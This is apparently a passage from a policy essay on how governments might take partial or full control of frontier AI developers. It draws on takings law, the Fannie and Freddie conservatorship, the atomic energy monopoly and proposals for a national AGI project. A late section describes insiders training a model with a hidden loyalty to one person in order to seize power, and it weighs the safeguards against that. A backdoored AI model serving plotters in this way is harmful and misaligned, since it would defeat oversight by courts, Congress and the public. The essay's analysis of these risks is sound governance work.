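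Courts treat rules that restrict a company without taking its property very differently. The main test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which arose when the city refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Supreme Court ruled for the city after weighing the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

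Suppose a rule delays one of Anthropic's models by 30 days and costs the company $500 million, which is only 0.13 per cent of $380 billion. The company could argue that it had invested without expecting government review, though that argument has weakened since the June export order. A rule that applied to every developer would also look more like ordinary regulation than a letter aimed at one company would. Anthropic would almost certainly get no compensation, especially since the Court held in 2002 that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

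| Government action, with Anthropic worth $380 billion | Likely legal treatment | Likely compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Taking all the shares | Taking | About $380 billion |
| Running the company for a year | Temporary taking | A fair rent, plus some losses the government causes |
| Permanently banning one model | *Penn Central* test | Probably nothing while the company can sell others |
| Delaying one model by 30 days | *Penn Central* test | Almost certainly nothing |

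Whether a company is owed compensation for a permanent ban on a model depends on what counts as the property. The loss is total if the property is the banned model, but may be small if it is the whole company. In *Penn Central* the Court refused to treat the air above the station as a separate property, which suggests that it would consider more than the banned model alone. It also noted that earlier rulings had upheld rules that cut the value of land by 75 per cent or more. For Anthropic in February, a 75 per cent fall would have been $285 billion. Those rulings concerned land, and no court has applied them to a frontier developer, but they show how much a company can lose without being owed compensation.

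A demand for a model's weights would raise a separate question of compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may have to pay if it reveals secrets it promised to protect. Anthropic would have a strong claim if officials leaked Claude's weights, but if they kept a secret copy for their own use, Anthropic could go on selling Claude and its loss would be harder to price.

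Compensation law therefore gives governments a strong financial reason to prefer quasi-nationalisation. A government that wants to decide when a model is released can buy the company for hundreds of billions of dollars, or it can impose a release rule and pay only to enforce it. The rule gives officials less power overall, but control over release may well be the power they care about most.

### The staff can leave

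Even a government that paid the full price would get only the shares, the computers and the weights. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, so the government cannot stop researchers from resigning unless it conscripts them. Truman also depended on his workforce, and the steelworkers stayed at work during the seizure partly because they expected the government to grant their raise. After the Court ruled against Truman, about 560,000 of them went on strike for 53 days and got essentially what the union had proposed four months earlier.

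AI researchers have more alternatives than steelworkers did. California does not enforce most noncompete agreements, and a few people's knowledge can determine whether a lab stays at the frontier. According to jhallard, there is no reliable recipe for a leading model. Researchers often have to work out why an experiment succeeded or a training run disappointed, and much of what they learn is never written down. Meta used enormous pay packages to hire top researchers from its rivals, but it had not caught up with the leading American labs when jhallard wrote in 2026.

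In jhallard's imagined case, the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. The staff comply but take twice as long as usual. Three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior safety researchers, and their replacements have to learn unfamiliar systems. Investors and customers then lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

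Events have not supported the prediction about investors. Anthropic's value more than tripled between February and November despite the blacklisting and the export order. But neither measure forced employees to build something they objected to, so the prediction about employees leaving is still untested. It seems more plausible than the one about investors, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety.

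A government that wanted only the current model could accept some resignations, because the weights would still work after the staff who made them left. But jhallard estimates that such a model would fall behind its closed rivals within a quarter. The government could also use AI for more of the research, since coding models already speed up much of a lab's daily work. It is uncertain how far AI could replace the staff who left, and the competitors they joined would benefit from it too.

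Paying compensation could make the staff problem worse. Many researchers own shares in their employer, so a buyout at market value would give them the money to retire or start a rival company. Officials could offer large bonuses to keep them, but many of the most important researchers are already rich, and jhallard thinks they care more about the mission and the work than about another million dollars.

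## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: takeover after financial failure

A government that takes over a healthy company needs the legal power to do so and has to pay for it. Both are much easier when the company is about to run out of money, because its directors may accept terms they would otherwise fight. In September 2008, the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with the consent of both boards. It did not buy out the shareholders, and it still controls both companies more than 18 years later.

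### How the companies came to need a rescue

Fannie and Freddie buy home loans from lenders, bundle them into securities and guarantee that investors will be paid. By 2008 they owned or guaranteed about half of American mortgages, worth more than $5 trillion. Private shareholders owned the companies, but Congress had created them and given them legal benefits that helped them borrow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *GSE Regulatory Reform*, those benefits helped lead investors to believe that the government backed the companies' debts, although it had made no such promise. The companies could therefore borrow cheaply while keeping little capital to absorb losses. When house prices fell and borrowers defaulted, that capital began to run out.

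The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency* explains that at first no agency had clear authority to deal with the insolvency of either company. The Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 30 July 2008 gave a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), powers much like those the government already had over failing banks, and the FHFA used them 38 days later.

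### What the boards agreed to

In a conservatorship, a government agency runs a failing company while private shareholders keep their shares. A conservator tries to return the company to a sound condition, whereas a receiver winds it up. The boards of Fannie and Freddie consented on 6 September, but they had little choice. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had told the companies' leaders that the government would act with or without their consent. The new law also protected directors from shareholder lawsuits if they agreed.

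According to Freddie Mac, the FHFA immediately took over all the powers of the shareholders, officers and directors. It replaced both chief executives and stopped dividends on the existing shares. It then appointed new boards and gave them back some powers, which it can withdraw. In March 2025 Bill Pulte, the FHFA's director, removed many of the directors and made himself chairman of both companies. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the companies would buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds to bring down mortgage rates. A private board might have made the same investment, but would have had to justify it to shareholders.

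The Treasury set its terms on 7 September:

- It promised each company up to $100 billion, a limit it later raised, to cover any gap between what the company owed and what it owned.
- It received senior preferred shares, which rank ahead of all other shares and paid a dividend of 10 per cent a year on the money drawn.
- It received warrants to buy 79.9 per cent of each company's ordinary shares for a thousandth of a cent each, at any time until September 2028.

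Intel's warrants, by comparison, have an exercise price of $20 a share. The Treasury reportedly limited its warrants to just under 80 per cent of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's shares to keep their enormous debts off the government's books.

The FHFA signed these agreements on the companies' behalf, so one part of the government was negotiating with another. Once the boards had consented to conservatorship, nobody with a reason to ask for better terms was involved, and the government could later change the deal without asking the shareholders.

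### The 2012 change and *Collins v. Yellen*

By 2012 the 10 per cent dividend came to almost $19 billion a year. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, the companies had for several years owed the Treasury more in dividends than they earned, so they drew more Treasury money to pay them. Each draw increased the next dividend.

In August 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the fixed dividend with a quarterly payment of each company's entire net worth above a small reserve. The companies no longer had to borrow from the Treasury to pay its dividend, but the Treasury would now receive nearly all their future profit, just as they were becoming profitable again. According to the Supreme Court news site SCOTUSblog, the companies paid about $200 billion under the new formula, at least $124 billion more than they would have owed under the old one.

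In total, the two companies drew about $191 billion from the Treasury and paid it about $301 billion. The payments counted as dividends, so they did not reduce what the Treasury was owed.

Shareholders sued, arguing that an agency whose job was to conserve the companies' assets could not give them all away. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Collins v. Yellen* in June 2021. The 2008 Act lets the agency, as conservator, act in the company's interests or its own, and the Court took the agency's interests to include the public's. The Act also bars courts from interfering with a conservator that stays within its powers, as Ballotpedia notes.

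The Court did agree with the shareholders that the president must be free to dismiss the FHFA's director at will, but this gave them no more say over the companies. It made the conservator of both companies directly answerable to the White House, and Joe Biden replaced the director the same day.

Claims for compensation have mostly failed too. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that companies in conservatorship had no right to keep their net worth from the government, so sweeping it was not a taking. In 2023 a jury awarded shareholders $612 million for a breach of the terms implied in their shares, but the government contested the verdict. The full award would be about 0.5 per cent of the extra $124 billion.

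Nielson (2021) quotes a remark at the Supreme Court hearing that described the 2012 change as "nationalizing the company". Strictly, it was a quasi-nationalisation because the shareholders still own their shares, but they lost both control and profit, so the difference mattered very little to them.

### Why the conservatorship has not ended

The first Trump administration stopped the profit sweep and let the companies rebuild their capital, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group. By 30 June 2026, Fannie had made a profit for 34 quarters in a row and had a net worth of $116.5 billion, according to Fannie Mae's *2Q 2026 Multifamily Earnings Highlights* (2026). Its ordinary shareholders have benefited little because its profits are added to what the Treasury must receive before other shareholders get anything, according to an analyst quoted in National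 Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae g-fee gains outweighed by loss provisions, valuations*.

In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he imagined the administration would tackle the ownership structure of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). By mid-November, the effort to return the companies to private control had collapsed, according to *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026).

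The emergency that justified the takeover ended long ago, but the government can keep control without making any new decision. To release the companies, it would have to decide how much of its claim to give up, and a mistake could raise mortgage rates for millions of voters. Government control of a rescued AI developer could last just as long if the rescue terms had no end date, especially if the armed forces had come to depend on the developer's models.

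### Could an AI developer reach that point?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's ultimatum because it had money and other customers. A developer that could not pay its staff or computing bills would find it much harder to refuse an "any lawful use" clause if the government offered a loan in return.

OpenAI is more exposed to this than Anthropic. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 per cent more than in the second (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). OpenAI therefore spent about $2.10 for each dollar of revenue, an improvement from about $2.50 in the previous quarter, but it still depends on investors.

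How long OpenAI can keep making losses depends largely on its share price. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A year of losses at the third-quarter rate would come to about $44 billion, which it could cover by selling shares worth about 3.5 per cent of the company. If investors valued it at a tenth as much, it would have to sell about 35 per cent. A developer could therefore get into trouble without losing any customers, because investors changed their minds about AI.

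Anthropic looks much safer financially. Its net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 was one of the largest in corporate history, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the operating loss was only $693 million and that operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. The company had $131 billion on hand even before its November listing, according to Mowshowitz.

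Anthropic's main risk is its commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. That is about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The commitments are manageable if revenue keeps growing quickly, but they could become a serious problem if growth stops and suppliers refuse to renegotiate.

Companies other than the AI developers do much of the borrowing behind AI. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The financing is circular when, for example, a cloud company invests in a developer that spends the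 money on the cloud company's computers. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and a large customer, and may still owe money on the data centres it built.

The Bank found that the British financial system had been resilient, and it did not predict that any developer would fail. Its warning matters here because governments rescue companies mainly when their failure would hurt many others. The failure of Fannie and Freddie clearly would have, since banks around the world held their debt and few private lenders could have replaced them. The failure of a single AI developer probably would not do such widespread harm today, but a collapse in confidence that hit several developers and their suppliers at once might.

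### The argument over a federal backstop

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the government could provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI infrastructure. She was describing a loan guarantee, in which the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. Lenders then charge less interest, and taxpayers carry the risk.

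Friar withdrew the word within hours and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its own commitments. Sacks, who was still the White House's AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because the country had at least five major frontier developers and others would replace any that failed. Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. But about a week earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to support electrical equipment manufacturers with grants and loan guarantees.

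Sacks's argument is a good one for the failure of a single company, but it does not cover a crash that hits all five companies. Publicly denying a government guarantee also has limited value. Fannie's and Freddie's securities carried statements that the government did not guarantee them, but investors assumed it would step in anyway, and in 2008 it did. If lenders come to believe the same about AI developers, they will lend too much at too low an interest rate, which makes a rescue more likely.

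A guarantee would also give the government influence well before any failure. Officials could attach conditions to it, and a developer that had built its data centres with guaranteed loans would need their goodwill whenever it wanted to refinance.

### A rescue without a conservatorship law

No statute gives an American agency the power to put an AI company into conservatorship. Existing powers cover banks, certain other financial companies, Fannie, Freddie and the Federal Home Loan Banks. A failed developer would normally go through bankruptcy, in which managers usually stay in charge under a judge's supervision.

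The government could gain control of a company by lending it money, even without a conservatorship law. No such law covered the insurer AIG in September 2008, when the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion and demanded a 79.9 per cent stake. A judge later ruled that the Fed had no power to take the shares, but he awarded the shareholders nothing because they would have lost everything in a bankruptcy. An appeals court then threw out their claim on other grounds. In 2009 the Treasury financed General Motors through bankruptcy and received about 61 per cent of the new company.

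Congress has since stopped the Fed from lending to rescue a single company, so a rescue on AIG's scale would probably need new legislation. That gives a developer only limited protection, because Congress can act quickly, as it did when it created the FHFA's powers only weeks before the agency used them. The government might also be able to fund a smaller rescue under existing law by paying in advance for military use of a developer's models.

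A private buyer would probably step in before the government did. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic. All three could want a failing developer's researchers and customers. Antitrust officials could challenge such a purchase, and the president could block a foreign buyer. The government could use these powers to set conditions on the sale without spending anything, as it did when Nippon Steel bought US Steel.

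### The proposal to turn failed developers into national laboratories

In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier posted *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* on his blog. The essay, co-written with Nathan Sanders (not the senator who wants half of the companies' shares), goes further than any of these rescues. It proposes full public ownership of the companies, but only if they fail financially.

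They argue that frontier AI may be useful to the public without being a good investment. Models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months as better ones appear. The leading models are so alike that competition keeps prices down, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. Yet the companies employ very talented people, and many users would miss their products.

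Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. Researchers and product developers would work in something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The data centres would become locally or regionally owned utilities with regulated charges, like public water or electricity companies. Public labs could train on properly licensed data, refuse advertising and avoid duplicating each other's expensive training runs. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs, though on a much smaller scale.

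The financial failure the essay describes looks less likely now than it did in August, at least in the near future. Anthropic has since gone public at a value of about $1.4 trillion, and OpenAI's growth has picked up. The essay says the timeline is unclear.

The most obvious objection to a takeover is cost. One reader replied on the blog that the government already had a $1.9 trillion deficit and that someone would buy the pieces of a failed company anyway. A failed company's shares might be nearly worthless, but running it would still be expensive. OpenAI spends about $84 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, about two-fifths of the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders give for the whole federal research portfolio. Paying customers would cover part of this, and a public lab could spend less by training fewer models.

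However, the government would be buying something that needs constant and costly replacement, so training less would make obsolescence worse. A public lab could accept being a year behind if its purpose were to give schools and hospitals a reliable model, but not if the government also wanted the best cyber defences.

The proposal could also drive away staff. Schneier and Sanders want to bring pay into line with the civil service, where most salaries stop just below $200,000, and they accept that dissatisfied employees would leave. Most existing national laboratories avoid this limit because contractors run them. Fewer researchers might leave after a crash than after a hostile seizure, since other AI companies would also be cutting jobs and the staff's own shares would have lost most of their value. But Google and Meta can fund AI research from their advertising profits, so the best researchers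 could probably still find jobs there.

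## The atomic energy monopoly and proposals for a single national AI project

The national laboratories that Schneier and Sanders want to copy grew out of an industry the United States government once owned outright. During the Second World War the army built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project, a secret programme that relied on universities and industrial companies. In 1946 Congress decided to hand atomic energy to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and banned private ownership of the field's most important materials and plants. Some people now want the government to similarly gather the most advanced AI research into one national project.

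### What the 1946 Act took over

The U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Existing owners lost title and were entitled to compensation. The Commission could lend material for medicine or research, but never enough to make a weapon. It also owned every plant that produced fissionable material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time.

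Private companies could still mine uranium, but once it left the ground they generally needed a licence to transfer or export it. They also needed a licence to use atomic energy commercially. Before granting the first licence for any new use, the Commission had to report on that use's likely social, political, economic and international effects, then wait 90 days while Congress considered the report. The Act cancelled patents on inventions that were useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material.

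The secrecy rules went further than ordinary classification, in which an official decides that a particular document should be secret. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. Such data was "born secret", meaning secret from its creation, unless the Commission decided that it was safe to publish. The government has argued that the rule covers even ideas that private scientists work out alone. In 1979 it tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before an appeals court ruled. A history of classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor as the only American statutes to set up a programme for restricting information.

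Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if the jury recommended it. Contractors had to promise not to show restricted data to anyone until the FBI had investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission had approved access.

Congress required the president to get the Senate's consent when appointing the five commissioners, and let him remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. It also allowed the Commission to make weapons only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year.

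### What the contractors decided

The Commission owned the plants but hired companies and universities to run most of them, an arrangement officials call "government-owned, contractor-operated". The table shows how the Act and the contracts made under it divided the main decisions at a production site.

| Decision | Contractor | Government |
|---|---|---|
| What to produce | Could advise | The president set the quantity of fissionable material at least once a year |
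| Daily operations | Ran the plant | Inspected it often and set safety and security rules |
| Staff | Hired and managed them | Could deny them access to secrets |
| Subcontractors | Could propose them | Had to authorise them |
| Who received the product | No say | Owned all of it and chose the recipients |
| Whether to continue | Could leave when the contract ended | Could choose another operator |

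Union Carbide, a chemical company, took over the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee in March 1948, according to the laboratory's list of operators. Monsanto, the previous industrial operator, had left when its contract expired. The University of Chicago was supposed to replace Monsanto but could not assemble a management team, according to the Oak Ridge National Laboratory Review. Union Carbide also ran the nearby uranium enrichment plants. Its managers could decide how to organise a shift or repair a pump, but they could not sell the uranium or build a competing plant. The company still controlled its chemicals and batteries business. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable separate business, so they would lose far more independence under the same arrangement.

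The University of California had even less say over the purpose of its work at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* (Seidel, 1992) recounts that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, chose the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as the laboratory's director. Officials selected the site, the equipment and many of the scientists before they negotiated the university's contract in February 1943. They did not tell the university's governing board what the laboratory was for, and they told the board's secretary that it would never employ more than 250 people.

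The university was involved partly because scientists objected to working in a military laboratory. A civilian employer made recruitment easier, and Seidel describes the contract as a compromise between those scientists and Groves. The university handled employment and purchasing, but the army kept control of the project. A national AI project might use a frontier developer in the same way, because researchers who would refuse to work for the Pentagon might stay at a company they already know.

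Contractors did not always work for profit. According to Furman's *Contracting in the National Interest* (1988), AT&T began managing the Sandia weapons laboratory in 1949 at President Truman's personal request, and took no profit or fee. AT&T could afford this because its telephone monopoly brought in a steady income. A frontier developer that has promised investors rapid growth probably could not.

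### How Oppenheimer lost his clearance

The Commission's control over secrets also gave it power over people, including those it did not employ full-time. After the war Oppenheimer chaired its scientific advisory committee, which in 1949 opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the Commission suspended his security clearance, citing his past associations with communists and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. A review board found him loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring the clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one on 29 June 1954, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

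Oppenheimer kept his job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and could still write about physics. But he could no longer see secret work or advise the government on it, and no other employer could give him that access. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the Energy Secretary annulled the decision because the process had been flawed.

An AI researcher who falls out with one company today can join another. Under a single national project with similar clearance rules, someone who lost their clearance would lose all access to the most advanced models. That would make it much riskier to argue for slowing down, as Oppenheimer did over the hydrogen bomb.

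### The partial reopening in 1954

By 1954 the government wanted private industry to build nuclear power stations. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors if they obtained a licence. It set out an application process with construction permits and hearings, and companies could challenge a refusal in court.

Under Section 52 of the new Act, the government still owned all "special nuclear material", the new term for fissionable material, so power companies had to lease their fuel. Congress did not allow private ownership until 1964, 18 years after the original takeover. The restricted data category and the state's monopoly on weapons remained.

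### Proposals for a national AI project

The best-known proposal for AI, *IV. The Project*, is partly a prediction. In this chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would have some form of project by 2027 or 2028 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at essentially all intellectual work. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less "voluntarily", Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

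Aschenbrenner did not think this required literal nationalisation. The labs might form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, or work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He expected private companies to sell civilian AI once the most dangerous period had passed, as Boeing used its experience of building bombers to make the 707 airliner. The 1954 Act offers some support for this, but also shows how long companies may have to wait. Axios noted in its summary of *Situational Awareness* (2024) that Aschenbrenner was an AI investor.

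In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a recommendation quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their equipment orders. These measures were less radical than the Manhattan Project comparison suggests, because companies could receive both without merging or giving up any shares.

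In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allied governments share the cost in return for aircraft and contracts. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips, build one large computing cluster and train a model on it as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would build bigger clusters and gradually bring in the remaining private and national projects.

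Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. If each criterion counts equally, the allied project ranks first overall and the other two tie for second. The rankings are Belfield's own judgments, which he presents as a contribution to a debate.

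Allies have bargaining power because the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. But the atomic precedent should make them cautious. Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, but the 1946 Act then barred the United States from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions in an AI partnership too, with allies consulted and free to withdraw. Withdrawing would not help them much if they had already handed over their chips and researchers.

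*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized powers build frontier models together so that they do not depend on the United States or China. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines who would own, fund and command an American project.

At least one bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, mentions nationalisation directly. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would make developers put their most advanced models through a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories. The department would also have to give Congress options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The bill would not authorise officials to take over a company, and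 it does not appear to have become law. Senator Sanders's plan for public stakes goes further, but it would still leave the developers as separate companies.

### What officials have done since

The Trump administration has invoked the Manhattan Project more than it has copied its methods. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to combine government supercomputers and scientific data with AI, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Leading AI companies agreed to work with the department, but they remained separate and kept selling their own models.

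In 2026 officials became much more involved in what those companies released and to whom, but still dealt with them one by one. Even the September accord left its signatories as separate companies, and there is no public evidence that officials have asked them to merge. So far this fits Cheng and Katzke's view that the government would rely on smaller policy levers instead of a central project.

Some of the events that Aschenbrenner expected to cause alarm have happened. One of his examples was AI that could hack critical systems by itself, and Mythos raised that fear in early 2026. His forecast still has two years to run. But a voluntary merger has become harder in one respect, because Anthropic now has public shareholders who would expect a good price for giving up their share of its profits.

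### The case for one project

Security is probably the best argument for a single project. Aschenbrenner argues that if Chinese intelligence made stealing a superintelligent model its top priority, no private company could stop it without extensive government help. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale developed by researchers at RAND, a think tank. That meant probably none could stop a cybercrime syndicate or a disloyal employee, let alone a major state. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, and the intelligence agencies could help it directly.

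This would make the work much less pleasant. Staff at the most secure government sites often work in windowless rooms without their phones. Officials examine their finances and relationships, and they may need approval to attend conferences abroad. Belfield expects such rules to make recruitment harder and slow down research. The rules also don't always prevent leaks. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at Los Alamos, passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union despite the Manhattan Project's isolation.

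A single project could also reduce the competition that gives American companies a reason to cut corners. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy in 2024 let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was getting ahead. A single project could set one danger threshold at which training must stop, without the risk that an American competitor would carry on.

The third argument is that a project with a large lead over China would have time to pause. If combining American chips increased the lead from six months to twelve, researchers who found a serious safety problem could work on it for up to a year before China caught up. Aschenbrenner describes this as spending some of the lead, and doubts that competing companies could coordinate to do it.

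### The case against one project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make the opposing case in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They think centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though they stress that they are very uncertain.

They accept that one project would reduce racing between Western companies, but think the benefit may be modest. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies examine one another's models and may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

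The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. China might respond by merging its own developers. In the example above, if that gained China eight months, the American lead would fall from twelve months to four, which is less than before the American merger. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to defend a pause even when the lead was large enough to allow one.

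Hadshar and Davidson also question the argument that a single project would be more secure. They argue that it would be harder to steal from but much more attractive to spies, who might start trying earlier. The government could instead require strong security at several companies, or provide it. This seems right for known methods of protection, which officials can share, but is less convincing for scarce resources such as experienced counterintelligence staff, whom officials would have to spread across several sites.

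They reject the claim that rising costs make a single project inevitable. If a frontier model costs $10 billion to develop and the market for such models is worth $25 billion, two developers can split the market equally and each make a profit of $2.5 billion. Higher costs may therefore reduce the number of developers without reducing it to one.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more pessimistic about every option that keeps AI development going. They rate a US national project as low-risk for misuse by criminals or terrorists, because fewer people would have the most dangerous models, but high-risk for loss of control of AI, war and permanent authoritarian rule. They rate continued private development as high-risk for misuse and loss of control, but medium-risk for war and authoritarian rule. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which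 wants governments to prepare for an international halt to frontier AI development.

The disagreement depends partly on which danger seems worse. Hadshar and Davidson put the probability of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, and say a higher estimate could change their conclusion. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is likely has more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for the ability to stop, but the exchange is worthwhile only if the project's leaders would use the extra time.

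### How a small group could seize power

A leader who wants to seize power illegally normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers must follow orders, officials must process them, and engineers must keep communications and electricity running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Very capable AI could do much of this work, so the leader would need fewer people to cooperate.

A single project would make it easier for a few insiders to have a much better model than Congress, the courts, journalists or opposition parties. Competing companies have to sell their best models or lose customers, which spreads the technology. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a project without Western rivals could keep its best model to itself.

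The insiders could also give the model a secret loyalty by training it to serve one person while it appeared to serve the government. Outside experts could find this hard to detect, and there would be fewer of them if nobody else were building comparable models. If officials then installed the model throughout the armed forces and civil service, the secret loyalty would spread to those institutions. Close ties between the project and the White House would remove another obstacle, because the people supposed to supervise the project might be the ones trying to misuse it.

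Aschenbrenner thinks private control is more dangerous. He argues that the chief executive of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, whereas the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American state. He is right that a company far ahead of everyone else would be a serious threat. But a general's refusal matters much less if AI systems can carry out the order instead. Several companies with similar models would provide a check on power that is missing under both a national monopoly and a single dominant company.

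Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI improved quickly enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. Foreign governments would then have reason to fear an American project even if they trusted the president in office when it began.

### Proposed safeguards

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a central project is a good idea, but proposes seven safety features for one:

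- reporting rules, an emergency channel to leaders and protection for whistleblowers;
- procedures for pausing training;
- a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers;
- an internal audit team and a separate team to estimate the risks;
- a group to follow rivals' progress and plan for crises;
- research into ways of verifying international agreements;
- limits on how far AI systems may run AI research themselves.

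Under the pause rules, even a junior engineer could briefly stop a training run. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and finally from the board. The president could also order a pause. She compares the engineer's power to the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. Giving junior staff this power could invite sabotage, but if only senior staff could stop a run for an hour, a warning might reach them too late.

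The board would vote before and after the main stage of training, before staff used a model internally, and before the model gained access to new systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe, and approval would require a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so following these rules would probably cause long delays.

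These measures are better designed to prevent accidents than coups. Plotters would use a model that already exists, and stopping a training run would not affect it. The votes on internal use and new permissions would help more, if the board could find out what insiders were doing. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an emergency plan for an attempted takeover from inside, possibly involving a shutdown or military intervention. Military intervention would not work if the commander-in-chief were behind the attempt. Her report does not cover the wider problem of concentrated power.

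The board's independence would also be fragile. One of her models is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president appoints with the Senate's consent for fixed terms. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one member, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. If a president could dismiss members of the AI project's board in the same way, he might eventually get the supermajority he wanted.

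### How far the comparison with uranium holds

Congress was able to monopolise fissionable material in 1946 partly because the government already had almost all of it. Making enough for a bomb required enormous plants, which the army had built, and there were no commercial nuclear power stations to close. Taking ownership of the little that private owners held cost almost nothing. AI developers, by contrast, are already large businesses, and buying one could cost more than a trillion dollars.

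AI companies' customers would also be much harder to ignore. More than a billion people use AI, and businesses have built it into their daily work. Abecassis and colleagues note that AI differs from earlier sensitive technologies because much of the economy may come to depend on it. A 90-day wait while Congress considered each new commercial use was tolerable for atomic energy in 1946, but it would immediately disrupt AI use. A national project could avoid this by leaving existing models on sale, but it would then control only the newest ones.

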